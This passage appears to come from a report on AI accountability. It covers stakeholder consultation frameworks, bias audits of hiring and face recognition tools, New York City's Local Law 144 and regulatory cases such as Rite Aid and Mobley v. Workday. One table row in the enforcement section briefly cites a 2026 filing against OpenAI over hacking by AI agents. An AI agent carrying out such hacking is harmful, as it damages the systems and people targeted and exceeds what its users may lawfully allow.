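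The same experiment also gives evidence against the objection. Of the six people who had left the space blank, five then read sticky stories, and all five listed harms afterwards. The sixth read ordinary stories and still listed none. Several participants worked for companies that required such assessments, and those who read sticky stories tended to think beyond routine compliance. A compulsory form can therefore prompt serious thought if the people filling it in believe it concerns their own work. But the participants were in a favourable setting, with a researcher watching for an hour, and stories that surprise people at first may not do so after repeated assessments.

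The problem remains when a measurement replaces the form. Dong and colleagues also describe interviews by Balayn and colleagues, which found that fairness toolkits can make practitioners more aware of unfairness but also encourage a checkbox culture and narrow their attention. A maker might adjust its screening tool until the toolkit showed equal false negative rates, then stop looking for problems the toolkit does not measure, such as rejections without a reason.

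## Stakeholder engagement: what is asked and what happens

People affected by a system may know about problems that a fairness toolkit misses. Suppose the screening tool selects 300 of 600 applicants in group A and 160 of 400 in group B, an impact ratio of 0.80. The calculation leaves out another 40 people from group B who gave up before applying because the CV upload page did not work with their screen readers. If the maker counted them as rejected, and nobody in group A had given up, group B's selection rate would fall from 40% to about 36% (160/440) and the ratio to 0.73.

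Those 40 people could have told the maker about the page if it had asked. Frameworks differ on whether a maker has to ask, when, and what it must do with the answers.

### What the frameworks say about consultation

The Bureau of Indian Standards' text of ISO/IEC 42001 defines an "interested party" as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or "perceive itself to be affected". This includes rejected applicants, investors and customers. Clause 4.2 requires the organisation to determine which parties are relevant, what they require, and which of those requirements it will address. The maker could record that applicants want reasons for rejections and then decide not to address that requirement. The clause does not require the maker to meet any applicants, although an auditor could ask how it knows what they want. ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on impact assessment,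 lists directly affected parties separately from other relevant ones, which makes them harder to overlook.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is more specific about what to do with feedback. One outcome under Govern is that organisations have practices to "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate" feedback from people outside the team that developed or deployed the system. Those people could be the maker's sales staff, so this outcome alone does not ensure that anyone listens to applicants. An outcome under Measure mentions affected communities, but organisations consult them only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance".

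Under another Measure outcome, users and affected communities can report problems and appeal against results, and the organisation builds this feedback into its evaluation metrics. For example, if appeals revealed that the screening tool misread foreign qualifications, the maker could start measuring the tool's error rate for applicants who have them. In its online Playbook, NIST recommends engaging stakeholders from the beginning, when their input can still inform the decision whether to pursue a project.

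The most detailed recommendations are in the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries. The guidance appeared on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It defines stakeholders as people or groups whose rights or interests a company's AI could harm, or their legitimate representatives. Engagement counts as "meaningful" under the guidance if it is two-way, in good faith and responsive to stakeholders' views. The guidance recommends that companies give stakeholders timely, truthful and complete information, and a chance to comment before major decisions that may affect them.

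The OECD asks companies to engage stakeholders at each stage of their work. Companies should consult people before and during a project, and involve them in devising remedies for harm. They can also let some stakeholders review tests. Afterwards, they should check whether the engagement was timely, accessible and safe, and publish how they carried it out. According to OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, the OECD's guidance covers aspects that many parallel laws and standards miss.

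The guidance is voluntary, but anyone who thinks a multinational company has not followed it can complain to a National Contact Point, a government-backed office that offers mediation and must issue a final statement. A rejected applicant could complain that a multinational maker had ignored applicants' views, though the office can only make recommendations.

In its chapter on voluntary codes of conduct, the EU AI Act encourages, in general terms, the "promotion of stakeholders' participation" in design. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), who quote this phrase in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, expect companies to look to guidance documents for the details. Article 61 gives people a firmer right, because it requires their consent to tests in real-world conditions. Refusing keeps them out of the test but does not stop the product's release.

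| Provision | Who counts | When the organisation hears them | What it does with their views |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 4.2 | Interested parties that the organisation considers relevant | No set time | Decides which of their requirements to address |
| NIST framework | People outside the team, including users and affected communities | Throughout the system's life, depending on risk | Considers and integrates feedback, and builds appeals into its metrics |
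| OECD guidance | People whom the AI could harm, or their representatives | Before major decisions and throughout | Responds to them |
| EU AI Act, codes of conduct | Stakeholders | During design | Not specified in the phrase |

Even under the OECD's guidance, the most demanding of the four, the maker can listen carefully, explain its reasons and carry on as planned.

### From informing to sharing the decision

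How much influence people have depends on the form of engagement. Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" (1969) ranked forms of participation by the power they gave citizens, and researchers have since applied it to AI. A simpler four-level scale is enough for the screening tool.

| Form | What the maker does | What applicants could change |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Tells applicants that software screens them and how to appeal | Only their own choices, such as whether to apply or appeal |
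| Consulting | Asks for comments on a draft design and replies to them | Whatever the maker agrees to change |
| Collaborating | Works with applicants to write test cases and choose which errors to measure | The tests and the design, although the maker has the final say |
| Sharing the decision | Gives a panel that includes applicants a binding vote on the threshold and the release | The threshold, and whether the tool goes on sale |

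The same engagement method can give stakeholders different levels of influence. Partnership on AI's *The Role of Stakeholder Engagement in AI* lists focus groups, workshops, interviews, user testing and diary studies as possible activities. A workshop could consult participants on the colour of a button or give them a binding vote on whether to release the tool.

Some rejected applicants may now be doing the same job elsewhere, and the maker's own data cannot contain this evidence. If 50 rejected applicants answer a questionnaire and eight have found such a job, the maker should examine those eight rejections closely but should not report an error rate of 16%. People who found work may be more willing to reply, and another employer hiring them does not prove that the rejection was wrong.

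If the maker only consulted applicants, it could study the eight cases and leave the tool unchanged. If it collaborated with them, they would help decide which cases become permanent tests. If applicants shared the decision, they could refuse to approve the tool until it passed those tests.

### What companies do in practice

Kallina and colleagues compared the aims of published guidance with companies' actual practice. They analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and campaign groups, but left out guidance written by companies. They found five expected benefits of engagement:

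- giving affected people more power over decisions (26 organisations)
- understanding the setting in which a system will operate (26)
- anticipating risks (22)
- increasing public understanding and trust (16)
- allowing public scrutiny and monitoring (15)

They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners about one system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each. They recruited 99 of the 130 through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and the rest through their own online networks. Of the respondents, 84% lived in Europe and 82% were men.

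The most common reasons for engaging stakeholders were to understand their needs (58%) or concerns (52%), make the system easier to use (48%) and meet customers' expectations (41%). Only 28% mentioned legal requirements, but those who did ranked them as their second most important reason. Increasing public trust (14%) and giving agency to people the system affects (11%) were much less common.

Kallina and colleagues classify the four most common reasons for engaging stakeholders as commercial. One of them, "understanding concerns", could also be an ethical aim, but the interviews support their classification. Nine of the ten interviewees described engagement as a way to meet clients' needs or find a market for the product.

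Companies mostly involved people who mattered to their revenue. Typical end users took part in 58% of projects and experts in the field in 23%. People who are affected by a system but don't use it took part in 11%, and the general public in 4%. The screening tool's users are recruiters, so its maker could test every version with users without ever speaking to an applicant.

The next table covers only respondents who expected their system to affect the group in question. The counts are calculated from the percentages Kallina and colleagues report.

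| Group | Respondents who expected an effect on it | Of these, how many involved it |
|---|---|---|
| End users | 97 | 60 (62%) |
| Affected non-users | 42 | 6 (14%) |
| General public | 37 | 3 (8%) |

Of the respondents who expected their system to affect non-users, 14% involved them, compared with 9% of those who expected no effect. The difference is not statistically significant, and Kallina and colleagues conclude that whether a system affects a group has no bearing on whether companies involve it. That conclusion is too strong, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +17 percentage points, so an expected effect could still make involvement noticeably more likely. The more important result is that 36 of the 42 respondents who expected an effect on non-users left them out, which does not depend on this test.

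Engagement also tended to come late. The most common methods were testing prototypes (42%) and testing usability (41%), and eight of the ten interviewees said most outside engagement took place in the later stages. None had worked out a system's objective with its users or other affected people. Three had used outside views to check whether an objective set by management was worth pursuing, which is the closest example in the study to engagement that could stop a project. For the screening tool, late engagement might mean that applicants test the upload page after managers have decided that software will reject people without human review.

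Kallina and colleagues attribute these patterns mainly to incentives. Eight interviewees said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Developers (44%), senior executives (35%) and company lawyers (35%) most often decided whom to involve, while staff responsible for ethics did so much less often (14%).

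They conclude that current practice does very little to share power or build public trust. It does more to anticipate risks and understand a system's setting, but mainly for groups that matter commercially. They doubt that companies will change without outside pressure and suggest a mandatory impact assessment at the start of a project, in which the company would have to report how it had agreed on the system's objective with affected communities.

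The survey may overstate or understate how much stakeholder engagement happens. Its advertisements mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it may have attracted people who were unusually interested in the subject, and Kallina and colleagues think practice elsewhere could be even weaker. But a quarter of respondents had worked on AI for less than a year, and a junior engineer may not know about a consultation that another department ran. The study did not measure the AI systems, so it cannot show whether those built with more engagement worked better or treated people more fairly.

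Kallina and colleagues summarise earlier research with similar findings. Groves and colleagues interviewed practitioners who were sympathetic to public participation and knew the best practices but rarely saw them used, often because of the time and money required. A review of 80 academic papers about software built with outside stakeholders found that most projects gave the stakeholders no power over the core objectives. Academic projects usually face less commercial pressure than companies do, so profit is probably not the whole explanation. Researchers, like managers, may prefer to choose their own goals.

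### Token participation

Critics use the term "participation washing" for engagement that gives an organisation legitimacy without giving participants influence. NIST warns that organisations can do this unintentionally when they treat engagement only as consultation, and advises them to be open about the purpose of the engagement. For instance, if the maker has already fixed the threshold, it should tell applicants before asking them to take part.

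More precise terms could also make a weak process easier to recognise, though they would not give applicants any more power. Kallina and colleagues would reserve "participatory development" for projects that involve affected non-users and at-risk communities, and use "expert involvement" for advice from specialists. The maker could not then present a usability test with recruiters as participation by applicants.

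Participation can also be unpaid work. An applicant who spends an evening finding faults in the tool improves a product that the maker sells. Kallina and colleagues consider how to reward participants an open research question, but paying them would be a reasonable start. Paying 30 applicants €20 an hour for two hours each would cost €1,200, which the maker of a commercial hiring tool could probably afford.

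Cost is a more serious objection for a company with many systems. A company with 300 systems that held one such consultation at each of five stages per system would hold 1,500 consultations and pay participants €1.8 million, before counting its staff's time. The OECD accepts that very large companies may be unable to consult people at every stage of every system. It suggests that they could engage stakeholders at a higher level, apply the lessons to individual products, and keep product-specific engagement for certain high-risk contexts. Hiring tools would probably qualify for product-specific engagement, because the OECD lists sorting CVs as a potentially high-risk use.

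Representation is harder to solve with money, because rejected applicants rarely have an organisation that speaks for them. Where direct consultation is impossible, the OECD suggests turning to independent experts, trade unions or civil society groups, but a union may know more about people who already have jobs than about rejected applicants. The maker could instead ask employers to invite a random sample of rejected applicants, which would be better than relying on volunteers. Even in a representative group, some applicants in group A might oppose a change that helps group B, and somebody would still have to decide whether to make it.

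Companies may also object that the public lacks the expertise to contribute. The OECD recognises that people who know little about AI can find it hard, and recommends investing in education and clear communication. How much expertise people need depends on the question. They can report a broken upload page without understanding machine learning. They would need an explanation to choose between equal precision and equal false negative rates, but the maker could give one in terms of how many qualified people out of 100 the tool would reject. Confidentiality can limit what a company shares, but the OECD still expects the company to make a good-faith effort to engage.

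### How an auditor could check for influence

Minutes and an attendance list can show that a meeting took place, but they are weak evidence that it influenced the maker's decisions, which might have been the same without it.

An auditor can begin by comparing the dates of decisions and consultations. Suppose managers approved the tool's release criteria on 1 March and the maker met 12 applicants on 10 March. Even if the minutes of that meeting are accurate, the applicants could not have influenced the criteria unless the maker was willing to reopen them.

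A log of comments is more useful if it records the maker's response to each one, the reason, who decided and what changed. An auditor can then trace a comment through to the code, the test plan or the threshold. The subjects of the comments matter as much as the number accepted. A maker that accepted 14 out of 20 comments could advertise an acceptance rate of 70% even if all 14 were about wording on the website and the six it rejected were about thresholds and appeals. In that case, applicants would have had no influence over how the tool selects people.

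A design change after a consultation doesn't prove that the consultation caused it, because the maker may already have planned the change. An auditor could check this if the maker had saved a dated copy of its plans beforehand. If the design stays the same, the consultation may still have been genuine, since applicants may have supported the design. The auditor should then look at which decisions were still open and whether the maker's reasons address what people said.

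The participants are the best check on the maker's records. An auditor could choose several people from the invitation list and ask them what information they received, whether the minutes include their objections and whether anyone replied. People who declined are also worth contacting, because the meeting may have been at a bad time or in a building they could not enter. These conversations should be confidential, because applicants may fear that criticism will harm their next application. Under the final draft of TS 12791, the auditor would also have the stakeholders' own statements on whether they are satisfied.

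The auditor can test some changes as well as trace them. If the maker repaired the upload page after complaints, the auditor could ask screen reader users to submit an application, then count how many succeed.

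## What tests of systems in use have found

An outsider can test a product without seeing its maker's files. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type.

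Overall, the programs got between 6.3% and 12.1% of the portraits wrong, but error rates differed widely between groups. Darker-skinned women were 21% of the sample but accounted for at least 61% of each program's errors. The table gives their error rates in 2017 and the results of a follow-up test in August 2018 that added two companies.

| Company | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
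|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether worse photographs explained the gap by looking separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses. Microsoft's program got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in these portraits wrong and made no mistakes on anyone else, so image quality did not fully account for the gap. The researchers cautioned that skin colour itself might not be the cause, because it may go together with facial shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the training data.

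The follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), found that all three companies named in the first study had released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, did worse than any of the three. These results fit the idea that public criticism made the named companies act, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too.

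IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, compared with 17.0% in the follow-up. IBM's rate was lower because it left out the hard cases, counting only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident.

In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on whether two photographs show the same person, which is a different task from guessing someone's gender. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white faces. For example, an algorithm that wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of white strangers might wrongly match between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 pairs of African-American strangers. A buyer would need the result for the particular algorithm, because the industry average is a poor predictor of it.

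### New York City's law on hiring tools

Researchers chose to run these tests, but New York City requires testing for some hiring tools. Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

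The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence. The law applies to jobs located at a New York office at least part of the time, remote jobs attached to one, and agencies located in the city. It covers screening even if a person makes the final choice, but not searches of a CV database for people who have not applied.

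The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses each group's *scoring rate*, the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law does not require calculations for age or disability. It also leaves the auditor to decide how to gain access to the tool, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

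The employer must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website, including the number of applicants, the rates and ratios, the data source and the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool, and tell them what the tool assesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out, but the city's guidance requires only instructions for requesting a reasonable accommodation under other laws.

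Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024) that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. Employers therefore cannot easily work out what a breach would cost.

The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates. If a New York employer's screening tool selects 50% of applicants from one racial group and 35% from another, the employer can comply fully by commissioning an audit, publishing the ratio of 0.70 and notifying candidates, and can then keep using the tool. A second employer whose tool selects both groups at the same rate breaks the law if it never commissions an audit. If each day counts as one violation, it owes between $15,000 and $45,000 after 30 days. The tool's maker owes nothing in either case, because the law's duties apply only to employers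 and employment agencies.

Publishing a ratio of 0.70 still carries a risk, because US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, though not proof of discrimination. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns that an amendment to state law highlights the danger of using a tool after data have shown a disparate impact. An employer with a poor result may therefore risk more by publishing it than by facing the city's fines.

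### What employers posted

Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search for audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023 the students looked through the websites and job pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
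| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Eleven employers had posted both, so 20 had posted at least one and 371 had posted neither. The true share of New York employers that had posted at least one may be even lower, because Wright and colleagues drew their sample from a list that included employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study. Most of the others had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample also provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

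It would be wrong to conclude that 371 employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and some of them are lawful:

| Possible reason | Would it be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is mistaken |
| It is using the tool while still looking for an auditor | Yes |
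| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the audit must be clear and conspicuous |

The law can apply to a screening tool at one employer but not at another. Suppose one employer bases 40% of its decision on the tool's score, 35% on a work test and 25% on references. The law applies because the score has the most weight. A second employer uses the same tool, with the same ratio of 0.70, but gives the score 35% and the work test 40%. The law does not apply there if the employer never uses the score to overrule other evidence. The public can't see these weights, so it can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance."

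Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios (2%) were below 0.8, although the paper's text gives the share above 0.8 as 96%. But auditors said in interviews by Groves and colleagues, summarised by Wright and colleagues, that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Several of the auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

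Selective publication could produce that contrast. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 50 of the audits contain a ratio below 0.8. If 40 of the employers with no ratio below 0.8 publish their audits but only five of the others do, 89% of the published audits will contain no ratio below 0.8. The interviews cannot establish how often this happens, because the auditors gave impressions, not a count. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had removed from its website an audit with ratios below 0.8, but the employer did not reply when they asked why.

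### What the published audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found less reassuring results in a larger collection of audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, they gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

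Much of the difference between 2% and 53% comes from what each study counted. Wright and colleagues' 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, a report with 30 ratios would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one below 0.8. Ratios within a report are not independent, but the calculation shows that both figures can describe similar tools. Some low ratios could also be due to chance, especially in small groups.

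The ratios are often unreliable. In 16% of the reports, the auditor used *test data* instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few records. The city sets no requirements for such data. Some audits used random numbers as the applicants' scores. Random scores tend to give every group a similar result however biased the tool is, so a ratio near 1 in such an audit is not evidence that the tool is unbiased.

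Most reports used real applicants, but the city lets an auditor pool data from several employers and from different kinds of job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of hiring systems in use, criticises the city's guidance for overlooking the difference between pooled ratios and ratios for each position. The screening tool can illustrate the problem:

| Position | Group A selected | Group B selected | Group B's impact ratio |
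|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 200 (80%) | 144 of 240 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Office | 120 of 400 (30%) | 32 of 160 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 280 of 600 (47%) | 176 of 400 (44%) | 0.94 |

Group B does worse in both jobs, but more of its members apply for the warehouse job, where the tool selects most people. The pooled ratio of 0.94 does not show either gap. A different mix of applicants could make the pooled ratio too low instead. US employment standards already apply to each position separately, so the city could do the same without inventing a new measure.

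For tools that give scores, comparing how many applicants score above the median can also hide a large difference in who is selected. Suppose 310 of the 600 applicants in group A and 190 of the 400 in group B score above the median. The scoring rates are about 52% and 47.5%, a ratio of 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 100 people with the highest scores, and 75 of them are from group A, the actual selection rates are 12.5% and 6.25%, a ratio of 0.50, which the law does not require anyone to publish.

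Many applicants also decline to give their race or sex, and auditors are not allowed to infer it. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some people. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing data could shift a group's selection rate. If the tool selected *s* of the *n* people known to be in a group, and *x* more people did not state their group, the rate could be as low as s/(n + x) or as high as (s + x)/(n + x).

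Suppose the tool selects 50% of group A and 170 of 400 known applicants in group B, or 42.5%. The reported impact ratio is 0.85. If another 50 applicants gave no group and all of them belonged to group B, its selection rate could be anywhere from 170/450 to 220/450, and its ratio from 0.76 to 0.98. In the audits that disclosed how many people's group was unknown, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. That is close to a worst case, because it assumes that all of these people belong to a single group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that they had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

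Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently because they made different decisions about which groups could serve as the comparison. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. New York's experience suggests that a requirement to calculate a specific metric also needs rules on data, missing answers and comparison groups.

### How the city enforced the law

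In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" after auditing the period from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to send the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

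The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the place of publication. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Neither count covers employers that kept an audit private or never commissioned one.

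The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this defence is weak because the department relied mainly on complaints. Applicants seldom know that a tool has screened them, and most of the test calls were misdirected. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of tools. Citing limited resources, it declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller held that the law allows proactive enforcement but the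 department rarely uses it.

Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

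Local Law 144 is one of those laws. In August the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still described the employer's duties as an annual audit, a published summary and a notice to candidates. Better enforcement of these duties would make more ratios public, but an employer with a ratio of 0.70 would still not have to change its tool.

### Causes, updates and procedures

A good outside test is strong evidence of how one version of a product performs on the inputs the tester chose, but much weaker evidence of why it performs that way. After *Gender Shades*, Microsoft and IBM both linked better performance to better training data, but neither disclosed enough for an outsider to check whether new data, a new algorithm or something else had reduced the errors.

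Two sound tests of the same hiring tool can appear to contradict each other. Suppose a researcher submits 500 applications to the screening tool twice, first with names common in group A and then with names common in group B, and the tool selects the same 220 people both times. The employer's audit reports an impact ratio of 0.70, meaning that the tool selected group B applicants at 70% of the rate for group A. Both results could be correct. The tool may penalize career breaks, which may be more common in group B, and changing the names would not detect that penalty. A researcher who tested only the underlying language model, through a public chatbot, would have tested a different product from the one the employer uses.

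Updates make results harder to compare over time. Of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 had a matching report for 2024. Without version numbers, readers often could not tell whether a tool had changed substantially between the two reports. If the screening tool's ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.80, the maker might have improved the tool, or the employer might have received different applicants.

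These tests do not show whether makers with good procedures also get good results. The studies of New York's law did not record whether a tool's maker had assessed its impacts, consulted applicants or obtained a certificate. *Gender Shades* provides only weak evidence of a link. In 2018 Microsoft set up an AI ethics committee and IBM published principles for trust and transparency, and both companies' error rates fell. But public criticism could have caused both the new procedures and the better products. Face++ said the least publicly in English, yet its error rate for darker-skinned women fell the most.

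A direct comparison of certified and uncertified makers would need many more makers than the 22 vendors whose tools the 116 New York audits covered. If 70% of certified makers and 50% of uncertified ones had tools with an impact ratio of at least 0.80, a study would need about 90 makers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a central public collection of audits, with a version number for each tool. Researchers could start to make the comparison if the collection also recorded which makers held certificates and if employers could not withhold poor results.

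## What regulators and courts have enforced

Publishing an impact ratio of 0.70 helps applicants only if someone has the legal power to act on it. Depending on the law they use, a regulator or rejected applicant may have to prove that the company lacked reasonable safeguards, that its system had unlawful effects, or that the company made false claims about either.

| Case | What the accuser has to prove | Stage |
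|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission and Rite Aid (face recognition in shops) | Missing safeguards that harmed customers | Settlement, 2023 |
| Massachusetts and Earnest Operations (student loans) | Missing tests and unequal lending | Settlement, 2025 |
| *Mobley v. Workday* (job screening) | Unequal effects on applicants | No ruling on the merits |
| Federal Trade Commission and IntelliVision (face recognition software) | Advertising that was false or lacked evidence | Settlement, 2024 |
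| California and OpenAI (hacking by AI agents) | Inadequate safeguards and misleading statements | Filed in November 2026 |

The three settlements ended without a trial, so no court tested those allegations.

### Missing safeguards

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff acting on these matches followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police.

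The FTC alleged five failures in its complaint against Rite Aid. The company allegedly did not consider the risk of misidentifying people, including the higher risk for some groups. It did not test the technology's accuracy before using it or ask its suppliers whether they had. It also used poor images, did not track false matches and did not train its staff adequately. Using blurry images broke the company's own policy, according to the FTC.

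A company that never measures its errors leaves little evidence of them. Suppose one in 10,000 visitors to a shop is in the database, and the system recognises 90% of those people but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. A million visits would produce 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so 92% of alerts would be wrong. An outsider can't calculate that percentage unless the shop records what happens after each alert. A regulator can avoid this problem by charging the company with failing to test the system.

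However, a missing test is not usually enough to make a practice unfair. The FTC must prove that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by other benefits. Its complaint against Rite Aid therefore described the searches and accusations as well as the missing procedures. A separate charge was closer to a pure process violation. A 2010 order already required Rite Aid to make sure that its suppliers protected personal data, and the company had allegedly carried out many of its checks on them orally and kept no records.

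Rite Aid's settlement with the FTC banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Before using such systems later, it must set up a monitoring programme, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. The order sets no maximum rate of false matches, but Rite Aid must stop using a system if it cannot control the risks. Good procedures would have been a strong defence, because their absence was the main allegation. A company would be in a much weaker position if it tested its system, found that it misidentified thousands of people and kept using it.

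In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, that addressed both the company's procedures and its models' effects on applicants. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its lending models for unequal effects. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement required Earnest to set up written governance for its models, test them for unfair lending and report to the attorney general.

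In both cases the remedy was largely procedural, even though the results had allegedly harmed people. One likely reason is that a regulator can require regular tests without deciding which error rate or difference between groups is acceptable.

### Unequal effects in *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from Workday, which makes personnel software. He received no offers, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025), a law firm's blog. He alleges that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

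In 2024 a federal court in California dismissed Derek Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination against Workday but allowed his claims of *disparate impact*, which concern a practice's unequal effects and do not require proof of motive. The court also accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. This matters to makers of hiring tools because New York City's Local Law 144 imposes duties only on employers and employment agencies.

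Mobley's own rejections would be weak evidence of discrimination. Even without discrimination, if each application independently had a 2% chance of leading to an offer, 13% of people who made 100 applications would receive no offers. So he and the other applicants need evidence about groups.

For race and sex, US law divides the proof into three steps. Applicants must first show that a specific practice causes a disparity, and the screening tool's ratio of 0.70 might be enough. The defendant can then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If it does, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. That alternative could be a version of the tool that predicts job performance just as well but selects 160 people from group B instead of 140.

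The work done to obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might help answer these questions, though the certificate itself does not. A study showing that the tool's scores predict performance would help at the second step. In an age discrimination case, a defendant can argue that it relied on a "reasonable factor other than age". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, issued regulations in 2012 under which it is relevant whether the employer assessed the effect on older workers and tried to reduce the harm. Good procedures can therefore be evidence in a case about outcomes, but they are not a complete defence.

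In 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age discrimination claims against Workday to proceed as a nationwide collective action. It found that Workday's use of its recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants could count as a unified policy, according to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*. Workday can ask the court to reconsider after both sides exchange evidence.

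Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal law on age discrimination does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had agreed in other cases. The trial court rejected the argument in March. Heather Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* summarised the March order as "not much, carry on." That fairly describes the case's progress, but the legal question affects every older applicant whom software rejects.

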